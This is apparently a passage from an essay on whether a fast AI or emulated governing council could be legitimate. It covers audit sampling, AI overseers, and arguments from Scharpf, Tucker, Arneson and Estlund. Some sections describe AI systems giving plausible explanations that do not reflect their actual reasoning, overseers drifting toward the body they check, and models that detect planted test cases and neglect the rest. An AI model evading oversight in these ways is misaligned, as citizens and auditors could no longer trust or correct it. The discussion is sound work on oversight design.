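A forum that cannot read every act can read a random selection. If a share p of the council's acts is faulty and an auditor draws n of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one faulty act is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a share p of acts is faulty, each randomly drawn act is sound with probability 1 − p, so a sample of n acts contains at least one faulty act with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1 per cent of acts are faulty, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At one act per council day, the transcript behind each act runs to 72,000 words, or 4.8 hours of reading, so nine people could read all 300 in only four working weeks.

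Rare faults are much harder to catch by sampling. If one act in 100,000 is faulty, a sample of 300 has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including one. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the auditor needs 300,000 acts, which is 300 days of the council's entire output and would occupy about 200 readers for a four-year term. (The exact number for a whole term is nearer 265,000, because the formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the total.) A rich state could pay for this, but the most dangerous fault might occur in only one act, such as a clause that quietly let the council choose its own successors. A sample of 300,000 out of the term's 1.46 million acts would miss that act about four times out of five.

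If a check of 300 acts finds no fault, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 1 per cent of all acts are faulty. Over a full term, that could still mean more than 14,000 faulty acts.

All of these figures assume that the record is complete. An auditor who samples transcripts will miss any deal the members made outside the room, such as over lunch.

They also assume that the council has no influence over what the auditor reads. The main danger is advance warning, because an hour's notice would give the members the equivalent of six weeks to tidy a file, and a minute's notice nearly 17 hours. The council would have to seal each record as it passed the act, for instance by publishing a digital fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters a word. A public lottery could pick the sample only after the records were sealed.

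Readers must also recognise the faults they see. If they notice a share r of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − pr)^n. Readers who notice one fault in ten must read 3,000 acts to have the same chance that readers who notice every fault have with 300, and readers who notice none will catch nothing however many acts they read.

For an emulated council, r might be fairly high because its members reason as their readers do, although they would have had decades to practise hiding bad motives behind good arguments. For an AI council whose reasoning no human could follow, r would be close to zero for any fault in that reasoning. Rost's joint failure depends on r, because information, debate and consequences all lose their value as r approaches zero.

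### Fast overseers and explainers

Other fast AIs could read everything, so no sample would be needed. Caputo, a legal scholar, argues in detail for using AI this way, though for American agencies rather than a council of this kind. Governments need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to check. American courts responded by asking whether an agency had compiled a record and given reasons, and largely stopped asking whether it was right. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during deliberations over a famous air pollution case.

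Caputo thinks AI could make it easier to understand what agencies do. A chatbot could explain a proposed rule to the people it affects and cite the passage of the record behind each statement. Legislators' staff could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate, and how the conclusion changes if they value future harms differently. AI overseers could examine every decision an agency makes, while human reviewers see only a few.

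The proposal works only if the resources needed for oversight grow more slowly than the complexity of government. Caputo expects this because checking a decision generally takes fewer resources than making it, and because auditors can reuse a good test on many cases. He accepts that if the resources needed for audits rise in step with complexity, his scheme would just add another layer of paperwork.

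His argument is stronger on this point, given the council's numbers. A single overseer running at the council's speed could keep up with all nine members, as any determined fast subject could. If it flagged the ten most troubling acts of each calendar day, six people working eight hours a day could read all ten transcripts. An overseer that noticed nine in ten faults would very probably catch the clause about the council's successors, which a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss.

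This holds as long as the members' real reasoning is visible. Caputo warns that AI systems can produce plausible explanations that do not reflect what drove a decision, and an overseer that read only the explanations would approve reasons the system did not act on. He proposes checking every citation against the record and testing whether the stated reasons predict what the system does in similar cases. If the council says that it refused a permit because of flood risk, for example, the overseer can check whether it refused other permits on the same flood plain, without needing access to the council's internal reasoning.

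Whoever controls the explainer would have great influence over citizens who can't keep up. An agency that ran its own chatbot could stress a rule's benefits and play down its costs without ever lying, so Caputo would require it to present credible alternatives and the best arguments for them, and would have an independent body sample its answers. In the council's case, the explainer would have to belong to the citizens from the start, and they would have to avoid simply agreeing with it. Caputo suggests watching for officials who never overrule an AI system, or who approve its recommendations faster than anyone could read them. The same checks would apply to the six people who read flagged acts.

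Some questions are outside an overseer's competence. Caputo separates the routine application of rules and technical rulemaking from choices about values, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, and argues that AI should set out such choices but not make them. An overseer could confirm that the council applied the same discount rate, which sets how much future harms count relative to present ones, to every project, but not that the rate was right, because that depends on how much people care about future generations.

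### Who checks the overseers

Citizens would find the overseers as hard to follow as the council. To address this problem in present-day agencies, Caputo proposes three layers of auditors: a unit inside each agency, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (the investigative arm of the US Congress), and a central office for the most important systems. These layers would be staffed at least in part by people working at human speed, so with a fast council the bottleneck would only move from citizens to auditors.

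The anonymous blog essay *Rapid fire governance* proposes a more radical scheme, a "trust relay" in which AI systems that humans had built and audited themselves would vet the next generation, which would vet the one after, and so on. Because one broken link would ruin a chain, there would be several independent chains whose systems audit one another, so that the scheme would fail only if every chain failed at once. The arithmetic is the same as for Bovens's parts of accountability, and so is the weakness. Three overseers that each miss one fault in ten let through one in a thousand only if their misses are independent. Systems trained on much the same text, by companies that copy one another's methods, may well share blind spots.

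Overseers could also come to side with the council. An inspector who worked alongside it for one calendar month would experience 83 years with it, and human regulators have started to favor the bodies they regulate in much less time. The blog essay proposes auditors that keep no memory of an inspection, to protect trade secrets, and the same approach would help here. Citizens could start a fresh copy of an AI overseer from the same saved state every calendar day, so that none spent more than 2.7 years with the council.

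Citizens could test the overseers without following them. A team of human auditors could take 300 real acts, plant a fault in each, such as a payment to a member's relative or a figure that does not match its source, and mix them in with the other acts an overseer checks. The auditors would then count how many of the faults it finds. If it finds all 300, they can be 95 per cent confident, by the same formula as before, that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of faults of that kind. Caputo would treat an update that materially changes an AI system's decisions as a change in the rules, requiring public notice, and citizens could likewise demand a new round of planted faults whenever anyone altered an overseer.

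An overseer that recognised the planted acts could do well on those and neglect the rest. Rost's point about models that detect tests applies to overseers as much as to the council, so the auditors' forgeries would have to be very convincing. The method can also test only for faults that people can invent, which rules out subtle errors in reasoning that no human can follow. Even if the council were incomprehensible, auditors could plant faults in the parts of an act that people understand: who gets the money, who received a hearing, and whether the law in force is the one the council passed.

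## Output legitimacy: the claim of independent expert bodies

Even if the council passed all these audits, slow citizens could still ask why they should obey it, and its defenders would probably point to its results. They could cite central banks as a precedent. Nobody elects the officials who set interest rates, and few voters could follow the models behind a rate decision. Most democracies accept this because they expect unelected experts to control inflation better than politicians would. If a central bank can govern money on these terms, perhaps a fast council could govern everything else.

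The precedent is weaker than it looks, partly because output legitimacy, as Scharpf defined it, never meant results alone.

### The two halves of government for the people

Scharpf's standard for output legitimacy has two parts, and a government must meet both. It must solve problems that people cannot solve alone, such as mass unemployment, and something must stop it from using its powers to enrich officeholders or crush a minority. For that protection, Scharpf relies on constitutional rights, independent courts, public debate that exposes self-serving policies, and officials who answer to the voters, directly or indirectly, rather than on officials' good character.

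Scharpf (2006), in *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, warns against equating output legitimacy with "output satisfaction". People who like a policy need no argument for obeying it, so legitimacy matters only when a policy hurts someone. Suppose a council routes a railway through a woman's house. Shorter journeys for everyone else give her no reason to accept the decision. She needs reason to believe that the institutions behind it generally serve the common interest and would have stopped a route chosen to enrich a member's relatives. Scharpf therefore holds that output arguments must concern the structures and procedures that produce policies, rather than the policy in dispute. A long record of good results is evidence that the structures work, but she would still want to know what they are.

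The fast council could not make up for lost input and throughput legitimacy by relying on output legitimacy in Scharpf's sense. Its slow citizens would have little influence on individual laws and limited means of checking procedure, and speed would also weaken the protective half of output legitimacy. Rights would survive best, because citizens could write them down at their own pace. But a human court could hear only a tiny fraction of cases, and a fast court would be another body that citizens could not follow. Citizens could debate only a few of the council's thousand acts a day, and members would often have retired before anyone could hold them to account. Scharpf rejects this kind of substitution for democracies in general, arguing that strength in one dimension cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

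A defender of the council could reply that Scharpf has built procedure into his definition, and that results alone should count. That is a different theory from Scharpf's, called instrumentalism, which holds that a government's right to rule depends only on the quality of its results. Central banks are no precedent for it, because democracies constrain them through laws, courts and legislatures.

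The two halves also conflict, because every safeguard gives somebody the power to block a decision, and Scharpf notes that governments with many blockers find it hard to act. Britain's constitution puts few obstacles in a government's way, while Germany's has made reform very difficult. The conflict would be far worse with a fast council, because even a month's suspension while a human court heard the railway case would last a lifetime for fast subjects.

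### Why governments hand interest rates to people nobody elected

Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, counts a public body as independent only if it controls its own policy instruments, its policymakers have secure jobs, and its budget does not depend on an annual vote. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, uses central banks as his main example.

The usual economic argument for making expert bodies independent is that officials who never face an election can make credible promises where politicians can't. Suppose a government promises 2 per cent inflation, and workers and firms agree a year's wages on that basis. Before an election, the government is tempted to cut interest rates, because extra spending creates jobs quickly and prices catch up later. Workers who have seen this before expect 5 per cent inflation and ask for wages to match, so the country ends up with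 5 per cent inflation and no extra jobs. A new promise from the same politicians would not help, because they would face the same temptation at the next election.

Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, extends this reasoning to regulators. He doubts that expertise explains delegation, since politicians write very detailed tax laws and can hire consultants when they need more expertise. The deeper problem is that a democratic majority holds power for a limited time and cannot bind the next one. A water company cannot dig up its pipes and leave, so politicians can win votes by forcing its prices below cost, and a company that foresees this will not lay the pipes. Majone reports that some economic historians use this problem to explain why nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, taking price regulation away from cities.

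A public inflation target makes such independence easier to accept. It stops the bank from choosing its own purposes, and anyone can check the bank's performance against it using published statistics. Majone calls this "accountability by results" and thinks it works only for bodies with narrow, specific objectives. A clear target also affects officials' motives, because it defines what doing their job well means. Tucker, drawing on the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, argues that technocrats want a reputation for doing their job well, whereas politicians want to be popular today.

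Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that this justification was losing its force. Inflation was then too low rather than too high, and monetary policy had come to overlap with decisions that elected politicians normally make, such as who gets credit. Tucker replies that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because low interest rates anger savers, who tend to vote, and because nobody would have trusted politicians not to inflate away the public debt afterwards. His reply explains why politicians' promises about inflation still lack credibility, but it doesn't address Summers's point about credit. The case for a central bank's independence weakens as its decisions do more to distribute gains and losses.

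### What experts may decide

As Scharpf summarises Majone's argument, a regulator that corrects an inefficiency can make some people better off without seriously harming anyone, so it needs no mandate from voters and politicians should not interfere with it. Policies that take from some people to give to others do need a mandate.

Scharpf finds it easy to "punch holes" in the distinction between measures that redistribute and measures that don't. Opening state monopolies to competition helped telephone customers and, to a lesser extent, railway passengers, but it also destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. Any competition rule benefits some firms and harms others. He accepts that most European regulation was still uncontroversial, so the distinction is useful as a matter of degree, but somebody has to judge how much a measure redistributes. Majone leaves the serious cases to elected politicians.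 If an environmental rule would destroy many jobs, they may overrule the regulator, as long as they do so openly and by a known procedure.

Tucker thinks economic arguments cannot settle when a legislature should delegate to an independent body, because most of government has trouble keeping promises. He would allow delegation only if the public broadly agrees on the purpose, politicians' own promises lack credibility, and the body does not have to make big choices about distribution or basic values. He says tax and social security fail the last condition.

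After public debate, the legislature must set the body a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. Its members must deliberate and have one vote each. The body must publish the principles it will follow when using its discretion, restrict people's freedom no more than its objective requires, and be open enough for elected representatives to decide whether to keep, amend or abolish the arrangement. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest, adds that legislators should plan in advance how they will monitor the body, and should object publicly if they decide it is failing.

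Several existing bodies fall short. The US Securities and Exchange Commission must protect investors, keep markets fair and help firms raise capital, but the law doesn't rank these goals, so a new chair can change policy by shifting the emphasis among them. Bank supervisors have insisted that they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition, so legislators can judge their work only after a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values. A council whose reasoning nobody could read would require the same trust.

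Experts cannot apply these conditions to themselves. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker concedes that no clear line separates politics from administration, and that what counts as political can only be decided through politics.

### The euro crisis

The European Central Bank relies on results for its legitimacy more than any national central bank does. It sets one interest rate for every country that uses the euro, under a treaty that makes price stability its goal. Governments agreed on the treaty unanimously, and parliaments or referendums ratified it, but changing the Bank's mandate would require unanimity again. Scharpf (2012), in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, argues that the Bank's authority could therefore rest only on output, which meant people had to believe that it would serve the common good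 better than politicians would.

In Scharpf's account, the Bank did what the treaty required, and a crisis followed anyway. Suppose, as a simplified example, that two countries of equal size share a currency, and prices rise by 4 per cent a year in one and not at all in the other. Average inflation is 2 per cent, so the bank is on target. If it sets interest rates at 3 per cent, borrowing costs 3 per cent after inflation in the country with stable prices, which probably has the weaker economy. In the other country it costs minus 1 per cent, so borrowers gain in real terms during a boom.

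Scharpf argues that this happened on a larger scale. The common interest rate was too high for Germany, where it prolonged a recession, and too low for Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, where it fed credit and property bubbles. When lending dried up after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, those five countries suffered most. By 2010 investors doubted that Greece could repay its debts, and the doubts spread.

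The costs fell very unequally. Governments that needed rescue loans had to cut budgets, lay off public workers and raise consumption taxes while unemployment climbed to levels Scharpf compares to the Great Depression. Before Portugal's 2011 election, every party with a chance of governing had to promise to carry out the rescue programme whatever the result. Taxpayers in creditor countries guaranteed the loans, which their parliaments could hardly refuse to approve. European policies were now visibly changing the lives of people who could not vote out the policymakers responsible. By 2012, Scharpf concluded, arguments from results had lost most of their plausibility, and European institutions lacked adequate input legitimacy to replace them.

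Scharpf was writing in the middle of the crisis, which the euro survived. His diagnosis was also disputed. European policymakers blamed overspending by national governments, though he points out that Ireland and Spain had brought their public debt far below the treaty limit. But the dispute supports his conclusion about legitimacy, because everyone could read the same unemployment figures and still not know whether the Bank, the treaty or the Greek government was at fault. The Bank could truthfully say that it had met its target even though many Spaniards had lost their jobs.

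Majone had once thought the Bank's legitimacy problems manageable, because anyone could measure its performance against inflation statistics. In *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default*, written during the crisis, he fears a total loss of democratic legitimacy at European level. In 2011 Ireland's budget plans reached the German parliament's finance committee before the Irish parliament had seen them. Majone also cites the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who argued that a new political system must meet people's expectations for a long time before they regard it as legitimate. An established system can survive some failure because people already believe in it. A fast council would be a new system, and although it would gain a thousand years of experience in its first calendar year, slow citizens would have had only one year to come to trust it.

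### Who says what counts as a good result

Scharpf judged governments by whether they prevented mass unemployment and extreme poverty and shared burdens fairly. In *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the European Union*, the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik and the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni accept that few people would object to these goals in general terms, but point out that people disagree about what a fair share is and how much social protection to give up for more growth. If freer markets serve the public better than stronger social protection does, then the EU's tendency to promote markets is not the failure of output that Scharpf considers it to be. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni conclude that any output argument has to justify the idea of the public interest on which it rests.

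Expertise cannot settle which outcomes are good. If a council closes a port, measurement might show that cleaner air will save 30 lives a year and that 4,000 dockers will lose their jobs, but it cannot show whether the lives saved justify the lost jobs. The people who bear the consequences have to say what they value, which is a form of input.

Sternberg (2014), in *Political legitimacy between democracy and effectiveness*, questions the common assumption that a government must trade input legitimacy against output legitimacy. Drawing on how European institutions justified themselves between the 1950s and the early 2000s, Sternberg argues that the two "necessarily go together" and that people keep redefining the relationship between them through public argument. One possible reason they go together is that nobody can tell whether a government has delivered what citizens want until citizens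 have said what that is.

Central banks partly meet this requirement. Under Tucker's conditions, an elected legislature chooses the objective after public debate, and the bank chooses only how to reach it. Slow citizens could set the council's goals in the same way, but their definition of good results, like any other instruction to the council, would soon be centuries old on the council's timescale.

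### The council beside a central bank

The comparison holds well for a fast body with one narrow job. Suppose it only stopped fraud on payment networks, and had to keep losses below a published share of all payments. Almost everyone wants fraud stopped, and anyone could check the figure. Politicians might be tempted to spare their friends' accounts, which is a reason to keep them out of daily decisions. Human officials could not do the work, because the fraud would be over before they met. This body would satisfy most of Tucker's conditions, although courts would still have to hear people whose accounts it had frozen by mistake.

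A council that governed everything would have no single goal. Citizens could give it twenty targets, but it would have to decide how much of one to sacrifice for another. Majone found the European Commission harder to judge than the Central Bank because the Commission's many functions gave it more discretion. Tucker accepts several missions in one institution only if they are closely connected and each has its own committee, most of whose members serve on no other. Every committee therefore needs at least two members of its own, so a council of nine could have at most four committees, and covering twenty subjects would take at least forty members.

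A council that governed everything would also have to make the choices about distribution that Majone and Tucker reserve for elected politicians. Taxes and benefits are the clearest examples, but when two publics live at such different speeds, even a timetable distributes burdens. If the council allows an extra hour for objections to a building plan, slow citizens wait an hour, while fast subjects experience the same delay as six weeks.

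The council's performance would also be harder to measure, for much the same reason that average inflation misled people about the euro. Suppose fast subjects produce 10 per cent of national output, slow citizens produce the other 90 per cent, and the fast part doubles every month. After four months the fast part has grown from 10 to 160. Even if the slow part has halved, from 90 to 45, total output has risen from 100 to 205. A council with a growth target could report great success, so citizens would need separate figures for each public.

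Results also arrive at human speed. A change in interest rates takes a year or more to feed through to prices. An emulated official who served for a subjective century would see one or two monthly inflation figures in her career, and would retire long before her decisions had any effect on them. She might care about her reputation, as Tucker's technocrats do, but only fast subjects could form an opinion of her work while she was in office. The concern for reputation that keeps a central banker loyal to her mandate would probably draw her towards the fast public.

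The strongest argument for central bank independence is that it makes promises credible, but that argument counts against an emulated council. A water company that needed stable prices for ten years would rely on about a hundred successive generations of officials. AI officials might keep a promise better if citizens regularly restarted them from the same saved state, but they would lose whatever they had learned since.

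The council's defenders would therefore have to rely on its expertise and its speed. Tucker considers expertise necessary but insufficient, because an expert body could give public advice and leave the decision to a politician. This is a strong objection to letting the council decide slow matters such as the pension age. The council could study the question for 2.7 years of its own time and give parliament a report tomorrow, and parliament could debate it for six months without much harm. The objection fails for fraud among fast subjects, who would have six weeks of their own time to move the money while a minister spent an hour reading the advice. Speed is therefore a good reason to let a fast body make binding decisions only when they concern things that happen at its own speed.

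Voters could remove the council's members at an election, whereas central bankers have secure jobs. But a national central bank operates under a legislature that can change its powers. Majone points out that the independence of Germany's Bundesbank came from an ordinary law of 1957, which a parliamentary majority could always change. In 1990 Chancellor Helmut Kohl pushed through an immediate monetary union with East Germany despite the vocal opposition of the bank's president. No comparable legislature stands over the European Central Bank, which is why Scharpf rejects the analogy between it and national central banks. A council that was itself the whole government would have none either, unless slow citizens kept a parliament of their own.

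Such a parliament would also need a workable way to reverse the council's decisions. Majone thinks overruling an independent body should be hard enough that its promises are credible, but not so hard that it loses legitimacy. Germany's merger rules strike this balance. The economics minister may overrule the Cartel Office, but must first consult another independent body and then face the political consequences in public, so ministers rarely do it. The same procedure would be much less effective against a fast council. If it took three months, the council would have passed about 90,000 more acts, some of which would depend on the one in dispute. Once overruled, the council could also pass a reworded version the same afternoon, and the minister would have to start again.

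## The argument that good results are enough

A defender of the council could give up the comparison with central banks and argue from results alone. If people live better under the council than they would under any other government, it might not matter that they cannot follow it and have little say in its laws. The argument runs as follows:

1. The point of government is to make people's lives go better and to treat them justly.
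2. Nobody has a basic right to a share in ruling.
3. The fast council governs better than any body that citizens could follow.
4. So the council may rule, and citizens should obey it.

The conclusion contains two claims, a right to rule and a duty to obey, and each needs its own support.

### Why only results might count

In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), the political philosopher Richard Arneson defends the instrumentalism on which this argument rests. He regards a political system as a tool and holds that a society ought to adopt whichever one would have the best consequences by impartial moral standards. The test compares feasible alternatives, so even a government with miserable results passes if every other would do worse. Arneson leaves open whether the standards are total happiness, a fair distribution of resources, a society whose members treat one another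 as equals, or something else, so people who care mainly about justice can be instrumentalists too.

Democrats care about the results of elections as well as their fairness, although some would deny this and defend elections purely as a fair procedure. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) asks why a state that cared only about fairness should hold a vote when it could toss a coin between the same candidates. Citizens would have equal influence over the outcome, because none would have any, and the state would save a great deal of money. Almost nobody would accept this, presumably because people expect voters to choose at least somewhat better than a coin. The dispute is therefore over whether anything besides results counts.

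Arneson thinks that only good results justify political power, and in particular that nobody has a basic right to a vote. *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson, 2009) opens with a line from a character in Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, "things belong to people who are good for them". Instrumentalists think political power should likewise belong to whoever uses it to produce good results.

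To make the idea plausible, Arneson imagines five strangers stranded on a mountain so steep that they have to rope themselves together. Three are experienced mountaineers who have led people to safety before, and two are novices. The novices ask for an equal vote on the route because the choice affects everyone equally. Arneson sides with the mountaineers, even when they use their greater strength to impose their decision. He argues that nobody has a right to take part in decisions if their participation makes the decisions worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm. A novice's bad choice would endanger everyone on the rope, so the mountaineers are not overriding them for the novices' own good.

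Arneson changes the story to meet two objections. The first is that the stakes are too high for a weak right to vote to show, so he makes the snow soft and the worst outcome a few broken bones. The second is that people would put up with such rule only in an emergency, so he makes the mountain so tall that the five spend their lives descending it. Arneson thinks the verdict stays the same in both versions.

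He offers the story only as an illustration. Everyone on the rope wants to get down alive, so they only have to choose a route, and experience can settle that. But citizens also disagree about what to aim for, which expertise cannot settle. The example therefore supports rule by the competent only where people share an aim, as they do in stopping fraud or disease.

A vote does not guarantee just treatment either. Arneson imagines a mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland with free elections and free speech, where a permanent Protestant majority uses its votes to subordinate Catholics. If fast subjects outnumbered slow citizens, the slow citizens could likewise keep their votes and still be subordinated.

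Arneson still supports democracy. In *Debate*, a short defence of the instrumental account, he says that democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. He thinks, though, that climate change may present problems that call for authoritarian solutions. On his account, a government that produced better consequences than democracy would have the claim to rule that democracy has now.

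### From better results to a duty to obey

Arneson derives the duty to obey from another example, in which a boat full of refugees sinks off a beach and the sunbathers must help if they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. Only the few with lifeguard training can organise a rescue that saves everyone, so the others must follow their orders rather than make useless or needlessly dangerous attempts of their own. Arneson applies the same reasoning to government. He argues that anarchy endangers vulnerable people, so everyone has a duty to support a working government. If only a nondemocratic government could work, which he calls a "big if", that duty would extend to it.

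The sunbathers owe obedience because they already had a duty to rescue people, and following orders is the way to fulfil it. Raz's *The Problem of Authority* (2006) revisits a general account of authority with the same structure, the service conception, which holds that authority exists to help people do what they already have reason to do. Its central condition, the "normal justification thesis", is that a person would act better on the reasons that apply to her by following the authority's directives than by following her own judgement.

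Suppose a workshop owner, who already has reason not to poison the river, has to decide in a hundred cases whether she can safely pour a solvent down the drain. Her own judgement is right in 70 cases and the council's rules are right in 95. If her mistakes are independent of the council's, she and the rules will disagree in about 32 cases, and the rules will be right in roughly nine out of ten of those. If she broke the rule every time she disagreed, she would be right in only 70 cases. She therefore does best to let the rule replace her own judgement instead of treating it as one more opinion. Raz calls such directives pre-emptive.

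This lets the council's defender give the owner a reason to obey laws that look wrong, even if the owner doesn't understand the chemistry. Rost considers it the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI government, provided that citizens can judge the government's record for themselves.

This doesn't give everyone a duty to obey every rule. A chemist who would get 98 cases right on her own has no such reason to follow the rules on solvents, although she may have one to follow the rules on pensions. Authority therefore varies from person to person and from subject to subject. Raz also adds an "independence condition", which excludes matters that people had better decide for themselves, even if they decide badly. Most of us would include marriage and religion. Slow citizens might add the character of their own country, and the council's competence would not show that they were wrong.

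*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* goes further, arguing that the normal justification thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic government is legitimate. A voter on the losing side may be confident that a new tax is a mistake and still think she must pay it, because parliament passed it properly and not because parliament is a better judge of taxes than she is. Raz himself has stressed that meeting the thesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for having authority.

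### Whether a faster government would be a better one

Some people who expect technological progress to speed up argue that slow governments will fail. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the years after 1925 at ten times the speed. The Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Because people would not speed up too, the effect would be the same as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

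Governments would then fail mainly by acting too late. If a dangerous technique spread from one laboratory to the whole world in three months, and a parliament needed eighteen months to regulate it, the law would arrive fifteen months too late to stop the spread. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect learning by trial and error, which has often taken a human lifetime, to be too slow.

They recommend building AI tools that help people decide, designing new institutions early and spreading power widely. They do not conclude that a fast council should take over, and they argue that some of the hardest decisions will come before trustworthy superhuman AI exists to make them.

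Their evidence also points to the danger of hurry. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the talks over Cuba, as writing that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The fast council would have plenty of time to think in those 24 hours, but it would lack news. Ships would still sail and ambassadors would still telephone at human speed, so its members might spend years reinterpreting the same few messages. If the other side had a fast council too, the advantage would vanish, because a crisis that took thirteen days of both councils' time would be over in less than 19 minutes.

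A faster body also makes more decisions, so it can make more mistakes even if its error rate is lower. Suppose a parliament passes 100 acts a year and gets one in ten badly wrong, while the council passes 365,000 and gets one in a thousand badly wrong. The council's error rate is a hundred times lower, but it produces 365 bad acts a year, compared with the parliament's ten.

An instrumentalist would say that counting mistakes is the wrong measure, because many of the council's acts would be tiny, it could repeal a bad one within minutes, and failing to act can also be a mistake. This is fair where evidence comes in as quickly as the decisions. The council could find out within hours that a rule against payment fraud was freezing honest customers' accounts. But a mistake about interest rates or how schools teach reading would take years to show up, and the council would meanwhile base further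 acts on the same wrong idea.

Even if the council governed better than any body that citizens could follow, that would not justify its unlimited rule under Arneson's test, which requires the best feasible arrangement. Suppose we could score governments by their results, and a slow parliament scored 50 while a council with unlimited power scored 70. A council that needed the parliament's consent for taxes and conscription might score 80, because the parliament would prevent a few disasters. An instrumentalist would then have to choose the limited council. To justify unlimited rule, its defender must make the much stronger claim that the council governs better without limits than under any set of them.

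The scores would also have to include effects that do not come through the laws. Arneson points out that experts might pass better laws and still leave people worse off, because having a vote may make citizens more public-spirited and cooperative. This speculation goes back to John Stuart Mill. The philosopher Jason Brennan objects that studies of actual democracies have not confirmed it. Arneson answers that such studies do not settle the matter, because we need to know how the same society would have fared under a different system.

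It would also be hard to choose the right rulers. Arneson doubts that anyone can write a neutral test that picks out people with good aims, since skill at reasoning and knowledge of public affairs serve bad ends as well as good ones. An AI council might pass every examination in economics and law and still pursue the wrong aims. The alternative is to give power to a group committed to a particular idea of justice. Arneson calls this the Bolshevik strategy and describes its record as horrible. He imagines a gentler version, a single ruling party devoted to most of John Rawls's principles, with full freedom of speech and religion but no elections. Even that party might have to use repression to stay in power, and Arneson thinks it should then give way, because "'justice' delivered by gulags is not justice."

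### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund denies that governing well gives anyone the right to govern. He divides the case for rule by experts, or "epistocracy", into three claims: that some political decisions are better than others, that a few people know better than the rest which ones are better, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. Many democrats dispute one of the first two, but Estlund grants both and rejects the third, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

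Estlund had already put the point to the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). He imagines Caplan saying that economists know best and should therefore have more votes. Estlund replies that even if economists do know best, some citizens could doubt it without being unreasonable, so we cannot expect all citizens to accept economists' greater power.

An instrumentalist can agree with much of this. Arneson denies that competent people have a right to rule, and thinks their competence matters only if giving them power would bring about better outcomes. So when a citizen asks what gives the council its authority, its defender can answer that everyone, including the citizen, is better off with this arrangement than with any other, without appealing to any quality of the nine members.

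Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports a different reply from Brennan, who thinks the fallacy is to treat expertise as a sufficient reason for holding power over others. An epistocrat can instead argue that incompetence is a reason for not holding it. Perhaps slow citizens should not regulate a market that runs a thousand times faster than they do, just as a jury that slept through the trial should not give a verdict. But Brennan's argument could exclude slow citizens from some decisions without justifying rule by this particular council, because other fast bodies might be equally competent, including one that fast subjects elect.

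Estlund's deeper objection is that nobody has authority over another person, or may legitimately coerce her, without a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Racists who think their own race should rule, the crazy and the vicious do not count as qualified, but many people who are simply mistaken do. Even if the pope really had a direct line to God, Estlund says, a state could not force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine on that ground, because one can deny the pope's special knowledge without being crazy or vicious. Estlund thinks any group proposed as the wisest rulers would face doubts of this kind.

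The council certainly would. A slow citizen might suspect that nine officials who have spent centuries among fast subjects have come to favour them. Even if she is wrong, her suspicion is sensible, and on Estlund's view it blocks the council's claim to rule her.

Sensible people also doubt democracy, but Estlund argues that it can still pass this test because it has less to justify. Under majority rule a voter who loses today may win next year, while epistocracy formally and permanently places some people under others. The same argument counts against letting slow citizens alone elect a parliament. Every fast subject would be permanently ruled by people who take what feels to those subjects like a lifetime to answer a letter, and fast subjects could reasonably object to that.

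An instrumentalist would object that Estlund's requirement can lead to worse results. Suppose the council would save 10,000 lives a year that a parliament would lose, and those who doubt this are reasonable but wrong. Under the requirement, we should keep the parliament, so 10,000 people a year die because we defer to mistaken doubts. Similarly, in the mountain example, if a novice had sensible but mistaken doubts about whether the mountaineers knew the way, Arneson would still let the mountaineers lead, and most people would probably agree.

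Estlund accepts that some people may judge political questions more accurately than any democratic procedure could. He still thinks democracy has the better claim to obedience, because a claim to rule people has to be one that all the qualified people among them could accept. He presents this requirement as a moral truth, not just a belief everyone already holds. Much then depends on who counts as qualified, which Estlund deliberately does not specify in full. If instrumentalists count, as they surely should, some qualified people reject the requirement itself.

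Some philosophers have therefore looked for an objection to epistocracy that does not depend on the requirement. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that the only plausible reason to obey experts is that their authority corrects for a person's own unreliability. If so, the council's defender has to show that citizens could not correct their mistakes just as well by taking its advice as by obeying its commands.

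### The surgeon and the unconscious patient

Plato's comparison between ruling and medicine seems to count against democracy, since nobody would hold a vote on a diagnosis. Estlund uses the same comparison against rule by experts. We defer to a doctor's expertise, but her right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent, and most of us have never consented to our government.

An emergency is harder for him to explain. An ambulance brings in an unconscious woman with internal bleeding, and nobody knows who she is. The surgeon operates without consent, and nearly everyone thinks this is permissible. Expertise and urgent need seem to be enough here, as the instrumentalist says.

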